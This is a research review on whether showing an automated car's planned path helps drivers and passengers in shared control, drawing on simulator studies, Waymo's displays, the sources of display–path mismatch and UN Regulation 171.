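A driver who shares the driving with a car's automation has to act on the planned path as well as watch it. Showing the path seems to make shared steering somewhat more acceptable to drivers, although they push against the automation about as hard as when the path isn't shown. There is no good evidence that showing it raises their trust. In the most relevant experiment, drivers could see the car's plan but still found the system opaque, partly because the car often kept doing the same thing after they tried to influence it.

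Under shared control, acceptance, trust and driving performance can easily change in different directions. A driver may like a system that makes the car easy to correct and drive better with it, yet trust the automation less because it needs so much correcting.

### Four ways to share the driving

*Shared and traded control for human-automation interaction* (Marcano, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes shared control, in which driver and automation do the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) points out that people can also influence the car's decisions without steering, by choosing a manoeuvre or telling the car what other drivers are likely to do. The table applies these four arrangements to a car approaching a parked van that blocks its lane.

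| Arrangement | Example at the van | What a hidden plan leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Both turn the wheel (haptic shared control) | The driver feels the wheel pull to the left | Whether the car is starting to pass the van or just correcting its position in the lane |
| Control passes back and forth | The car asks the driver to take over | What the car was about to do, and whether the driver should do the same |
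| The person picks the manoeuvre | The driver presses a button to pass the van | Whether the car is waiting for a gap or has rejected the request |
| The person predicts what others will do | The driver warns the car that the van may pull out | Whether the warning has changed the car's plan |

When a driver disagrees with the car and can't see its plan, it is hard to tell which of them is wrong. Suppose the driver wants to pass a van and the car brakes. The car may have detected a cyclist the driver missed, in which case the driver should let it brake. It may be programmed to wait for a larger gap than the driver would accept, which is a matter of preference. Or it may have mistaken the van for the end of a queue, in which case the driver should override it. The braking feels the same in all three cases. Displaying a path that ends behind the van gives the driver more time to decide whether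 to intervene, but it doesn't show why the car is braking.

A hidden plan also makes it hard to know whether an input has worked. If the driver presses the button to pass and nothing happens, the driver can't tell whether the button is broken, the car is waiting, or the car has rejected the request. If the displayed path bends round the van straight away, the driver knows that the car has accepted the request before it starts to move.

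### When both turn the wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor applies a light turning force, or torque, to the steering wheel, and the driver can go along with it or resist. Labrujere (2020), in *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback*, a master's thesis from Delft, used a controller that calculates the torque roughly like this:

torque = *a* × planned steering angle + *b* × heading error + *c* × sideways error

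The errors are the differences between the car's current direction and position and those in the plan. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set how strongly the wheel pulls. Every term describes the present moment, so the driver can feel which way to steer now but not what the car will do in five seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels almost 140 metres in that time.

Labrujere tested whether a visible path fills this gap. Twenty-four people drove a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h and repeatedly came up behind slower cars. The guidance began to overtake either early, 12.5 seconds before a collision, or late, 4.7 seconds before. Each person drove with three versions:

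- The first had only the guidance through the wheel.
- The second added a purple line on the road that showed the planned path for the next five seconds.
- The third also showed the driver's own options: where the current steering would take the car, the last moment to pull out and the first moment to pull back in.

Usefulness and satisfaction ran from −2 to 2.

| Measure | Guidance only | With planned path | With planned path and own options |
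|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, early overtake | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Usefulness, late overtake | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Satisfaction, early overtake | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Satisfaction, late overtake | −0.82 | −0.52 | −0.38 |
| Drivers who followed the planned early overtake | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Acceptance differed significantly across the three versions overall (p = 0.028 for usefulness and 0.014 for satisfaction), but not between any two of them. The published degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated the 144 ratings as coming from 144 different people. This usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so the evidence for a gain in acceptance may be stronger than these p-values suggest.

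Driving performance changed less. Showing the planned path did not significantly change the total torque with which drivers and automation opposed each other (p = 0.56). With the path shown, this torque was 6% lower for early overtakes and practically the same for late ones.

More drivers followed the planned overtake when the display showed only the path, but they rated the display highest when it also showed their own options. With that version, hardly more drivers followed the plan than with no display. People may accept shared control more readily when they can see that they are free to ignore it. This is tentative, because Labrujere sorted drivers into followers and non-followers after the main tests had found no effect on their steering.

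The timing of the overtake mattered more than seeing the plan. The displays raised satisfaction by 0.3 to 0.5 points, whereas drivers rated early overtakes more than a point higher than late ones with every version. The path was fixed in advance and took no account of the slower car ahead, so before a late overtake the purple line ran straight through that car for some time. A driver could reasonably have thought that the automation hadn't detected it.

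Labrujere's experiment comes closest to a direct test of whether a visible plan makes shared control more acceptable. Its statistical results cover acceptance and steering but not trust. Researchers don't seem to have repeated the comparison in 2025 or 2026.

An earlier Delft experiment, *Complementing Haptic Shared Control with visual feedback for obstacle avoidance* (Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2019), also added a path to haptic guidance. The display showed the path the car would take if the driver kept turning at the current rate and the sharpest turns the car could make, but not the automation's plan. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at about 85 km/h, and obstacles appeared in their lane, sometimes less than two seconds ahead.

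| Measure | No support | Path only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap to a sudden obstacle | 1.13 m | 0.99 m | 1.35 m | 1.26 m |
| Steering reversals per second on straight road | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Vreugdenhil and colleagues report that adding the path to the guidance increased acceptance, but they give no ratings. With the path shown, drivers steered more calmly on straight road but passed nine centimetres closer to sudden obstacles. The researchers suggest that drivers left less room because the path made them surer of where the car would go. Nobody hit an obstacle, so the experiment can't show whether the smaller gap was less safe. Some participants said the graphics drew their attention away from the road far ahead and toward the road just in front of the car.

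### When control changes hands

In a takeover, the driver has to get ready quickly and then choose the right manoeuvre. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues found that graphics on the road helped drivers choose the manoeuvre but didn't help with their first reaction.

Twenty-five participants played *Angry Birds* on a tablet while a simulated level 3 car drove along a motorway. Whenever the car came up behind a slow vehicle, the seat vibrated and the driver had to take over. Sometimes the driver had room to pull out ahead of faster cars approaching in the next lane, and sometimes the driver had to brake and let them pass.

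In the baseline, drivers had only the vibration. The other displays highlighted the slow vehicle with a sphere, covered the free lane with a green carpet, or showed a green arrow pointing left. When the driver had to brake, a red barrier replaced the carpet and a red arrow pointed backwards.

| Measure | Vibration only | Sphere | Carpet | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when braking was necessary | 77% | 79% | 85% | 84% |
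| Correct decisions when there was room to pull out | 96% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Typical time to change lanes when there was room | 7.0 s | 6.7 s | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Drivers looked back at the road after about 1.5 seconds with every display, probably because the vibration had already alerted them. When braking was necessary, drivers made about six more correct decisions in every 75 takeovers with the carpet than with vibration alone. The sphere made drivers brake unnecessarily, perhaps because they took it as a sign of danger.

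Participants rated the arrow significantly more useful than vibration alone (p = 0.003), but the carpet's difference from vibration alone was not significant (p = 0.071). They rated neither display significantly more satisfying than vibration alone. Eriksson and colleagues did not measure trust.

The carpet and arrow showed drivers what to do rather than what the car would do. The results therefore support using graphics on the road to help drivers decide, but provide little evidence about the value of seeing the automation's plan. The advice was also always right. When braking was necessary, drivers with the arrow turned their heads less at one point than drivers with only the vibration, possibly because they no longer felt they needed to check the next lane. If so, a mistaken green arrow could lead them to steer into traffic.

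Another simulator study shows that information about the automation can encourage too much reliance. He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, tested 48 drivers in a car that steered and kept its distance but needed supervision. One display showed takeover requests and how well the automation could cope. Compared with a basic display, it made drivers rely on the automation more and prepare less often for conflicts developing ahead. When a display also showed the surrounding traffic, drivers prepared more often than with the basic one. Neither display showed the planned path, so the study can't establish which effect a path would have.

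### A steering wheel that turns early

A driver holding the wheel could feel the car's plan without looking at a display. In *Looking Ahead* (2017), Johns, Mok and colleagues built a simulated car whose steering wheel turned one second before the road wheels did. In a second version, the two turned together, and a ring of lights on the steering wheel's rim showed the coming turn. Sixty people supervised the car with one of these versions or with an ordinary wheel. Near the end of the drive, the car wrongly followed another vehicle onto a motorway exit.

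Drivers with the early-turning wheel switched off the automation 1.12 seconds after the road wheels began to turn, compared with 1.61 seconds for those with an ordinary wheel (p = 0.03). They also stayed about half a metre further inside their lane. The lights made no significant difference.

The wheel moved one second before the car began to turn, but drivers reacted only half a second earlier than those with the ordinary wheel. They took 2.1 seconds to react after the wheel first moved, longer than drivers with the ordinary wheel took after the car began to turn. Drivers probably lost some of the warning time because a small turn of the wheel is easy to miss or misinterpret until the car starts to turn.

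Despite the better performance, neither version significantly changed how trustworthy, helpful or confusing drivers found the interface. With about 20 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Drivers also gave these ratings after the car had mistakenly tried to leave the motorway, so a large rise in trust would have been surprising.

The early-turning wheel has a problem that a line on the windscreen avoids. If a driver takes over while the wheel is showing the next second's steering, its position doesn't match that of the road wheels. In the prototype, the road wheels then turned as fast as possible to match it, which could jerk the car to one side. This caused no trouble in the experiment because the car was travelling straight before the exit, which kept the mismatch small. Johns and colleagues conclude that a shared steering wheel has to keep the car's current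 steering, the driver's input and the automation's next action separate.

### When the person picks the manoeuvre

A driver can also leave the steering to the car but decide which manoeuvres it makes. *Should I stay or Should I go?* describes a "cooperative sneak peek" interface that uses this division to combine the car's precise sensors with human judgement. In *Shift the gaze*, Illgner, Milicic and Baumann studied drivers of level 2 automated cars who had to confirm manoeuvres such as entering a roundabout. They tested whether these drivers look towards the planned trajectory after checking the crossing traffic, as drivers do when they steer themselves.

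People may like this kind of cooperation because it gives them something to do. In *Strong Together* (2020), a simulator study, drivers felt significantly more autonomous and competent when they helped the car decide than when it drove by itself. *Strong Together* concludes that collaboration works well for quick, easy decisions, but the study did not compare a visible plan with a hidden one.

A visible plan should be especially easy to interpret when the driver has asked for a particular manoeuvre, because the path either includes it or doesn't. It is harder to interpret when the driver has only given the car information.

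### Telling the car what other drivers will do

People can often anticipate other drivers better than software can. Someone who sees a truck nearing the end of a merging lane knows it will have to move over, even if the software predicts that it will go straight. In the system developed by Wang and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute Europe, the driver can point out the truck and leave the response to the car.

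The driving software predicts several ways the traffic might develop and calculates a trajectory for each. It then picks a trajectory by weighing how likely each development is against the trajectory's drawbacks for safety, comfort and time. When the driver selects a vehicle, the software raises the probability that that vehicle will change lanes to 100% and plans again.

This can change the plan. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the software estimates a 5% chance that the truck will cut in.

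| Plan | Cost if the truck stays in its lane | Cost if it cuts in | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Slow down | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At first, continuing has a lower penalty than slowing down. The driver's warning reverses this, so the car slows. But if the truck were so far ahead that its cutting in would carry a penalty of only 1, continuing would still be the better plan, and the driver would see no change even though the software had used the warning correctly.

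In *Watch out!* (2020), Wang, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth first tested a way for drivers to warn an automated car about other vehicles. Drivers in a simulator looked at a vehicle that worried them and said "Watch out", and an experimenter secretly made the car slow down or change lanes according to a fixed procedure. Drivers found the function useful, but it did not significantly change their trust. They had no display of the car's plans, and they asked to see more of what it had detected and what it intended to do.

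The comparison favoured the new function because the car could not predict other vehicles' behaviour at all without the driver's help. The fixed procedure also made the car respond more simply than real driving software, which can take a warning into account and still keep the same plan.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues connected the function to driving software that had already driven on public motorways and added the display that drivers had asked for. A screen behind the steering wheel showed the lane markings, the vehicles the car had detected and an arrow for its planned path. A small red arrow appeared next to any vehicle that the software predicted would change lanes. If the driver looked at a vehicle and pressed a button, the vehicle turned red on the screen to confirm the selection.

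The researchers' own test drives show how this should work. As the car approached a van on an entrance lane, the screen gave no sign that the software expected the van to merge. When the driver selected the van, the car slowed gently to let it in, but without that help it braked hard when the van moved over. The display was useful before the driver acted because it showed that the software needed help.

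But the driver had only a few seconds to notice this, and sometimes pointed out vehicles that the software had already predicted would change lanes. Wang and colleagues also suggested that people might feel more comfortable because they would feel more in control, even when their input hardly changed the car's path.

### Drivers could see the plan and still found it opaque

*Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022) then tested the system with 15 people in a simulator, although the software had driven on real roads. Each person took three 12-minute motorway drives, the first and third without the new interface and the second with it. They selected a vehicle by looking at it and tapping the steering wheel twice.

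Driving performance improved with the interface. The car followed less than two seconds behind another vehicle an average of 4.8 times per drive, compared with 7.0 times without the interface, and spent about 20 seconds that close instead of 25. It also had more time to respond to slower vehicles before reaching them.

Acceptance is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues measured user experience instead. The average score was 4.90 with the interface, 4.69 on the drive before, and 4.65 on the drive after, but the differences were not significant. In interviews, six people valued being able to influence the car with little effort, and some enjoyed contributing.

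Trust scores on Körber's questionnaire did not differ significantly between the three drives, either overall or on any of the questionnaire's six parts, including the one on understanding. With 15 people, a study like this would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest gain. The interviews are more informative and consistent with the questionnaire results. Eleven of the 15 participants said it was sometimes unclear what the car was doing after their input.

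One likely reason is that drivers made about ten inputs each, and only 49% of these inputs changed the car's behaviour. Nine people found it annoying or confusing when they selected a vehicle and nothing noticeable happened. This suggests that being able to give input isn't enough to make people comfortable.

The software had reasons for not reacting, but the display didn't show them:

- The planner ignored vehicles more than about 100 metres away, even if they were very likely to cut in.
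- Before the lane markings allowed merging, the software assumed that other drivers would obey them, whatever the person had predicted.
- Sometimes there was already enough room, so the car had no need to slow down or change lanes.

The selected vehicle turned red, showing the driver that the car had registered the input, but the planned path visibly stayed the same. This makes it look as if the car understood the input and ignored it. The driver might have assumed that the car was about to respond if the plan had been hidden. Showing the plan can therefore make a disagreement more obvious without making it easier to resolve. A few words such as "Already enough room" might have helped more than a clearer picture of the path.

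This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The drives differed only in whether the interface was active, so drivers apparently had both the display and the ability to make inputs, or neither. Seeing the plan may have raised trust while having to help the car lowered it. Four people said they felt obliged to intervene, which made the car seem less able to cope. One complained, "If I start indicating all the time, it does not feel automated." To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some drivers only the display and others only the ability to make inputs.

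Several people also said the display's red arrows were too small, and four found it hard to judge distances on the screen. Technical problems sometimes made the simulated car overcorrect during lane changes. Wang and colleagues excluded the affected parts from the analysis, but the overcorrections may still have influenced drivers' opinions.

Five drivers disliked it when the car reacted immediately, either because it felt unsafe when they hadn't checked the surrounding traffic or because it made using the system feel too urgent. When the situation allows a delay, the car could show the new path briefly before following it, which could give drivers time to check the traffic.

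Wang and colleagues suggest showing the software's reasoning, or letting the driver choose whether the car evaluates a warning or follows the driver's suggestion directly. Following the suggestion directly would make disagreements rarer but remove a safeguard. When the driver only supplies a prediction, the software still checks whether a lane change is safe, so a mistaken prediction should at worst cause an unnecessary manoeuvre.

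### Showing the reason and who is in charge

The European research project PRYSTINE designed a display that includes the reason for the automation's actions. The system by Marcano and colleagues helps the driver stay in lane and takes a stronger hold of the wheel when the driver is distracted or a collision seems likely. Much of the extra torque comes from this term:

extra torque = *K* × (best steering angle − driver's steering angle)

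The system raises *K* as the risk increases. If *K* doubles, a driver holding the wheel ten degrees away from the best angle has to resist twice as much extra torque, even though neither the planned path nor the driver's steering has changed. A displayed path can't explain this change because it shows where the car should go, but not how much torque the automation will apply to keep it there.

The PRYSTINE display uses a slider to show how much control the automation has, and words and a symbol to show who is driving. An animation shows why the automation has stepped in, for example because the driver is weaving. A colour-coded map shows where the car is likely to drive itself later in the journey. If the driver ignores an urgent takeover request, the display shows the manoeuvre the car is about to perform, such as stopping in the emergency lane.

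This addresses a problem that drivers had in the *Hybrid Eyes* experiment, but the published test doesn't show whether it works. In that test, twenty professional designers chose between symbols, colours and wordings for a display, without sharing control of a car. They preferred informal messages such as "You drive" to formal or technical ones in 58% of choices, and some said the informal wording inspired more trust.

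In a later simulator study, *From the Concept of Being "the Boss" to the Idea of Being "a Team"* (2021), five drivers compared the shared-control system with manual driving and two kinds of lane assistance while a second task repeatedly distracted them. The researchers concluded that shared control offered the best balance of performance, safety and comfort. But the study did not compare the system with and without its display, and five drivers are too few to say much about acceptance in general.

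Other designers have tried to show only how the driver and the car divide the work. *Exploration of increasing driver's trust in a semi-autonomous vehicle through real-time visualizations* (Koegel, Furet and colleagues, 2021) presents a concept in which a circle stands for the driver and a square for the automation. The shape in front shows which of them is leading, and its size shows how much effort that one is putting in. This could help a driver who isn't sure whether the car is steering, but at the parked van the driver would still not know whether the car was about to pull out.

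## What do vehicles in service show, and is it the path they will follow?

Waymo's driverless taxis already displayed their planned path to passengers in the first months of paid service. The company's descriptions of the display from 2025 and 2026 are less specific, and mostly mention the route, the surroundings and the arrival time. They give no figures for how closely the displayed path matches the one the car then drives. UN rules for supervised cars require notice of some manoeuvres, but an icon or a few words could be enough.

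### What passengers see in driverless taxis

The most detailed account is an interview with Ryan Powell, then Waymo's head of user-experience research and design, in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*. At the time, Waymo had been carrying paying riders in Arizona for about four months. The passenger screen showed the car's trajectory as a green path. Messages below it indicated why the car had stopped, or that it was waiting for pedestrians to clear before turning. The car used sound sparingly, for example when it braked suddenly for something the passenger couldn't see.

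The screen simplified what the sensors recorded. Riders liked to see the arms and legs of pedestrians and cyclists move, so the screen showed these people as moving laser points. Waymo had tried drawing other vehicles the same way, but lasers reflect only off the surfaces facing the car, so the vehicles looked half finished. The designers worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, and switched to flat blue rectangles. The switch was reasonable, since a half-drawn car didn't mean that the software had misjudged it, but a rectangle looks the same when the software is unsure.

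Later descriptions don't mention the green path. In slides with safety data up to June 2025, Waymo invited riders to follow what the car sees and "the route it's taking". Waymo's app-store description promises a view of every car, pedestrian and cyclist, and of the "planned route". A Waymo help page describes a green line for the car's route to the rider and a blue one for the route to the destination, but neither line shows the car's trajectory.

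Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's transport regulator in January, lists the arrival time, destination details and instructions for an interrupted trip among the things the in-car screen shows. It also describes a few messages about what the car will do next. If a rider presses "Pull over", the screen and speakers confirm the request and add that the car is looking for a safe spot. If a rider asks the car to pull ahead at the end of a trip, the screen shows the new drop-off point, which the rider can accept or cancel. In both cases riders learn where the car is trying to stop, but not the path it will take to get there.

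Pedestrians can also see from an icon on the roof that the car is yielding, and Waymo's staff can play messages through the external speakers, such as "I'm planning to move but need more space."

In July 2026 Waymo presented a new interface for its Ojai vehicle. Its announcement, *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), describes three screens that change depending on where people sit, a simplified view of the trip's status, and a "Calm Mode" that dims the screen and shows very little. It doesn't mention a planned path, though the screen may still show one. A minimal display probably suits passengers who are reading or watching something.

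The Ojai also has a voice assistant, Google's Gemini, which can answer questions about the journey and about Waymo. It has no access to real-time driving data, so it can't look up why the car has just braked. A passenger who asks anyway could easily mistake a general answer about how the cars drive for the actual reason.

The best evidence on Chinese services comes from the Guangzhou taxi experiment, in which the operator's own screen showed the planned path. Xie and colleagues note that the screen did not show the car's speed during the rides. They also write, citing other publications, that robotaxis from Pony.ai and WeRide display their trajectories. Their examples don't include Baidu's Apollo Go, so what its passengers see remains unconfirmed.

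### What drivers see in supervised cars

Level 2 displays seem to show which functions are switched on more than what the car will do next. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, reviewed 23 displays from 20 well-known car brands, including some from concept cars. The displays differed mainly in how they showed the gap to the vehicle in front and the lanes the car had detected. Some also showed a steering-wheel icon. The review doesn't describe any display that shows a planned path.

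Some of these graphics could be mistaken for a planned path. In one common design, a carpet on the road ahead represents the gap to the next vehicle. In another, a highlighted lane means that steering assistance is on. A driver who has seen a planned path drawn as a carpet might think either graphic shows where the car will go.

Kim and colleagues turned the designs into 45 generic pictures and showed each of 1,080 people one of them. How a picture showed the lanes or the gap made no significant difference to whether people understood who was steering or controlling the speed. Text did help people understand that they had to keep their hands on the wheel. With a hands-on-wheel icon and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", 94.4% understood this, compared with 87.8% with the icon alone and 82.5% with neither. The instructions had already told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel,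 so the message's true benefit may be larger.

Trust did not vary with the display. This is weak evidence about the effect of showing a planned path, because none of the pictures showed one and nobody was in a moving car.

There is even less evidence about Tesla's screen. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of partly automated cars, 12 of whom drove Teslas. One Tesla driver wanted "a better depiction of how far it's crawling" during a lane change. Her comment suggests the display gave her some information about the manoeuvre, but not enough. We can't tell from it what path the screen draws or how far ahead.

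| Vehicle | What the sources describe | Is a planned path confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, first months of paid service | Path, road users, reasons for stopping | Yes, by the company |
| Waymo, 2025 and 2026 | Surroundings, route, arrival time | Not mentioned |
| Driverless taxi in Guangzhou | Path and detected traffic, without speed | Yes, by researchers |
| Pony.ai and WeRide | Trajectory | Second-hand only |
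| Baidu Apollo Go | Nothing | No |
| Level 2 displays from 20 brands | Lanes, gap to the vehicle in front, steering icons | Not mentioned |
| Tesla | One driver's complaint about lane changes | No |

None of the sources gives the length of a path in metres or seconds, so it is unclear how much warning any of these displays provides.

### How the displayed path can differ from the driven one

The most benign cause of a mismatch between the path shown and the path driven is a change of plan after the picture appears, for example because an oncoming car speeds up. Remote staff can also trigger a change. According to Waymo's January filing, they can help a car route around an obstruction or make a multi-point turn, so the new plan may depend on something that neither the passenger nor the car's sensors could see.

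A second cause is delay, which can misplace the line on the road and also leave a plan on the screen after the software has replaced it.

Smoothing can create a path that the car never planned. Suppose there is a box in the road, and the planner switches from passing 1.5 metres to its left to passing 1.5 metres to its right. A line that jumps across the screen looks alarming, so the designers draw the average of the last five plans. At ten plans a second, the line moves across in steps:

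| Time after the switch | Actual plan | Displayed line |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1.5 m left | 1.5 m left |
| 0 s | 1.5 m right | 0.9 m left |
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m right | 0.3 m left |
| 0.2 s | 1.5 m right | 0.3 m right |
| 0.3 s | 1.5 m right | 0.9 m right |
| 0.4 s | 1.5 m right | 1.5 m right |

For about two tenths of a second, the display shows the car driving over the box. A driver might dismiss this as a glitch, but one of Perry and Ammari's interviewees said that his Tesla did drive through large boxes in the road. If the display regularly draws such lines when nothing is wrong, drivers will learn to ignore them even when the car is about to hit something.

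Finally, separate software may calculate the displayed path. For instance, the displayed path might follow the middle of the lane on a map while the driving software calculates its own trajectory. The two will agree on most ordinary roads, which makes the display look trustworthy. They are most likely to disagree when the driving software has misread the scene, and the screen may then show the path staying in the lane while the car leaves it. This is the worst kind of mismatch for a supervising driver, because the display can no longer reveal a failure that the car gives no warning of.

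Engineers could tell these causes apart by recording what the screen showed, what the planner intended and where the car went. For any moment in the future that the path covers:

driven position − displayed position = (driven − planned) + (planned − displayed)

The first bracket covers changes of plan and imperfect steering. The second covers everything the display adds, such as delay, smoothing and separate calculation. Suppose that, for a point two seconds ahead, the screen shows the car 1.2 metres to the left and the planner intends 1.5 metres, but the car waits in its lane, at zero. The total difference is −1.2 metres, made up of −1.5 from the change of plan and +0.3 from the display. The total alone can mislead because, in this invented example, the display's error partly cancels the difference caused by the change of plan.

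A small second bracket would mean that the display shows the current plan accurately. The first bracket can't always be small, because a car that never changed its plan would be dangerous. But if it is often large, the display will show passengers many manoeuvres that the car doesn't make, and showing less of the plan might serve them better.

### When one network does the driving

When the planner and the screen use the same list of detected objects, a passenger who notices that an oncoming car is missing from the screen knows that the plan doesn't account for it either.

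An end-to-end model weakens this connection. It is a single neural network that turns camera images into a path. Engineers train it on recorded drives, adjusting it to bring its proposed path closer to what the human driver did. The network doesn't need to contain a list of objects. Engineers can train an additional output that marks pedestrians and vehicles for the screen, but the path doesn't have to depend on that output. The screen could show a pedestrian who had no influence on the path, or omit one for whom the car is braking.

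The path may be easy to display if the network produces a series of future positions. Some networks produce steering and braking commands instead, so engineers have to estimate a path, for example by calculating where the current steering angle would take the car. That works for a fraction of a second, but at the start of a bend the line would run straight off the road.

Some models also write a reason for their action, which passengers often want more than the path. But a network can learn to write plausible explanations without learning to write ones that accurately describe what determined its path. It may write the explanation first and then produce a path partly based on it, or produce the path first and explain it afterwards. Even when the explanation comes first, the path can depend mostly on the images and hardly at all on the words.

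The simplest test is to compare the model's written explanation with its planned path. If the explanation is "slowing for a pedestrian", the path should have the car slow down. This test catches obvious contradictions, but a match proves little on its own. If cars in the test recordings carry on 90% of the time, a model that always wrote "carrying on" would match a sensible path in 90% of cases.

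In a harder test, engineers edit the pedestrian out of the images and run the model again. If the car still slows in the same place, the pedestrian probably wasn't the deciding reason, although the pedestrian and a red light behind them might each have been enough to slow the car. Engineers can also keep the images and change the sentence to "the road is clear". If the path stays the same, the sentence is a commentary and not part of the driving decision, though that may be good for safety because a wrong sentence then can't cause a wrong manoeuvre.

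Giving a false reason could do more harm than giving none. If someone reads that the car stopped for a pedestrian when it actually stopped for a shadow, they will look for the pedestrian and, finding no one, may conclude that the car detects more than they can see. They would then be taking a mistake as evidence of competence.

### The explanations drivers invent

Drivers who can't find out why their car did something tend to come up with a theory. Perry and Ammari's participants had all owned their cars for at least six months, and talked for 45 to 90 minutes about behaviour that had surprised them. One thought that his car stopped in busy streets because it sensed too many things at once. Another thought that the car had too little input to keep going on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota. A third, whose car tried to stop at the crest of a hill, guessed that it couldn't detect the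 road beyond.

These theories affected how people used the cars. One driver avoided the automation on crowded boardwalks, and another took over at complicated junctions when the car seemed to be "committing to the wrong road". A displayed path could help drivers like the second one. If the line had pointed towards the wrong road, he could have intervened before the car turned.

Showing the planned path would have helped much less with "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply for no visible reason, because the path would have continued straight ahead. One driver suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it, while another wondered whether the camera saw a hole in the road but admitted that he didn't know. Even a display of the planned speed would have shown that the car was about to brake but not why, though a second's warning is of some use to a driver with traffic close behind.

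Showing the planned path would not have prevented surprising handovers either. Drivers described the automation switching off in heavy traffic or just before a sharp bend, and some had switched it off accidentally by touching the brake or gripping the wheel. They needed to know that the system was reaching its limits and about to stop driving, which a planned path does not show.

Perry and Ammari suggest letting drivers look up which sensor data triggered a manoeuvre, report problems in a structured way and see whether other drivers have had the same trouble. Only one participant described using a button that sent a recording to the manufacturer. He kept pressing it on a gravel road near his home, and the car eventually improved there, but he never learned whether his reports were the reason.

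The interviews show that owners with months of experience can still be puzzled by their cars. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked about surprising events and relied on people's memories. The researchers did not check the owners' theories against the cars' software, so some of the theories may be right. The claim that drivers didn't know about one another's problems is too strong, since one participant had read about the automation disengaging just before other people's accidents.

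The software may also be old, since 10 of the 12 Tesla drivers had "FSD Beta", a name Tesla dropped in 2024. The study didn't compare displays, so it can't show that a better one would have replaced the drivers' guesses with accurate beliefs.

### What the rules require cars to announce

The UN rules for supervised systems do require some notice. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect on 22 September 2024 and covers level 2 systems, which help with both steering and speed. Countries that apply the regulation use it to approve new types of vehicle. The United States isn't one of them, so the regulation did not protect the drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed.

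The amount of notice depends on who starts the manoeuvre:

| How the manoeuvre starts | What the driver must be able to see beforehand | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| The driver commands it | No advance notice, only an indication once it is under way | None |
| The car proposes it and the driver confirms | The proposed manoeuvre | Enough time to confirm, with no fixed number of seconds |
| The car starts it by itself | The intended manoeuvre | At least three seconds "where possible" |

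At 130 km/h, a car travels 108 metres in three seconds. People in the 2023 photo experiment took more than three seconds on average to respond to an unsafe path, though they also had to click an answer. The original text left blank the detailed requirements for manoeuvres the car starts by itself, marking them "Reserved".

The regulation defines a manoeuvre more narrowly than most research does, as a change of trajectory that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so steering around the parked van counts but stopping behind it doesn't. The three-second rule therefore doesn't cover the unexpected braking that troubled many of the drivers interviewed. A vaguer clause, which requires messages to encourage understanding of the system's "intended control outputs", could cover braking, but it sets no lead time.

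These clauses do not require the car to show a path. The notice must be visual, clear and timely. For manoeuvres that the car proposes or starts, the manufacturer must also explain the timing of the notice to the approval authority. An arrow with the words "Changing lane" could be enough. If the car cancels a lane change, it must alert the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. This rule is useful for a display whose plans keep changing, because it helps the driver distinguish a cancelled manoeuvre from a late one.

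Another clause limits how long a driver can study a plan on the dashboard. The car has to monitor where the driver is looking, and the regulation doesn't count the dashboard or instrument panel as relevant to the driving task. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn the driver no later than five seconds after they look away. A driver who needs more than a glance to understand the displayed path could therefore get an inattention warning while checking what the car is about to do. This favours very simple graphics, or graphics close to the driver's view of the road.

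These are the original rules, and they are still changing. A set of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a further proposal to change the requirements for starting manoeuvres. In December 2025 a more extensive revision was still a working draft, according to the site's *UN Regulation No. 171*. Documents under discussion included a proposal on reporting manoeuvres that the car starts while the driver isn't paying attention.

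Regulation 171 doesn't apply to systems that take over the whole driving task. UNECE covers automated lane keeping in a separate regulation, No 157, under which the activated system has primary control for extended periods without further commands. The person in such a car doesn't have to approve each lane change, so the main safety argument for advance notice of manoeuvres no longer applies. They do need a timely request to take over.
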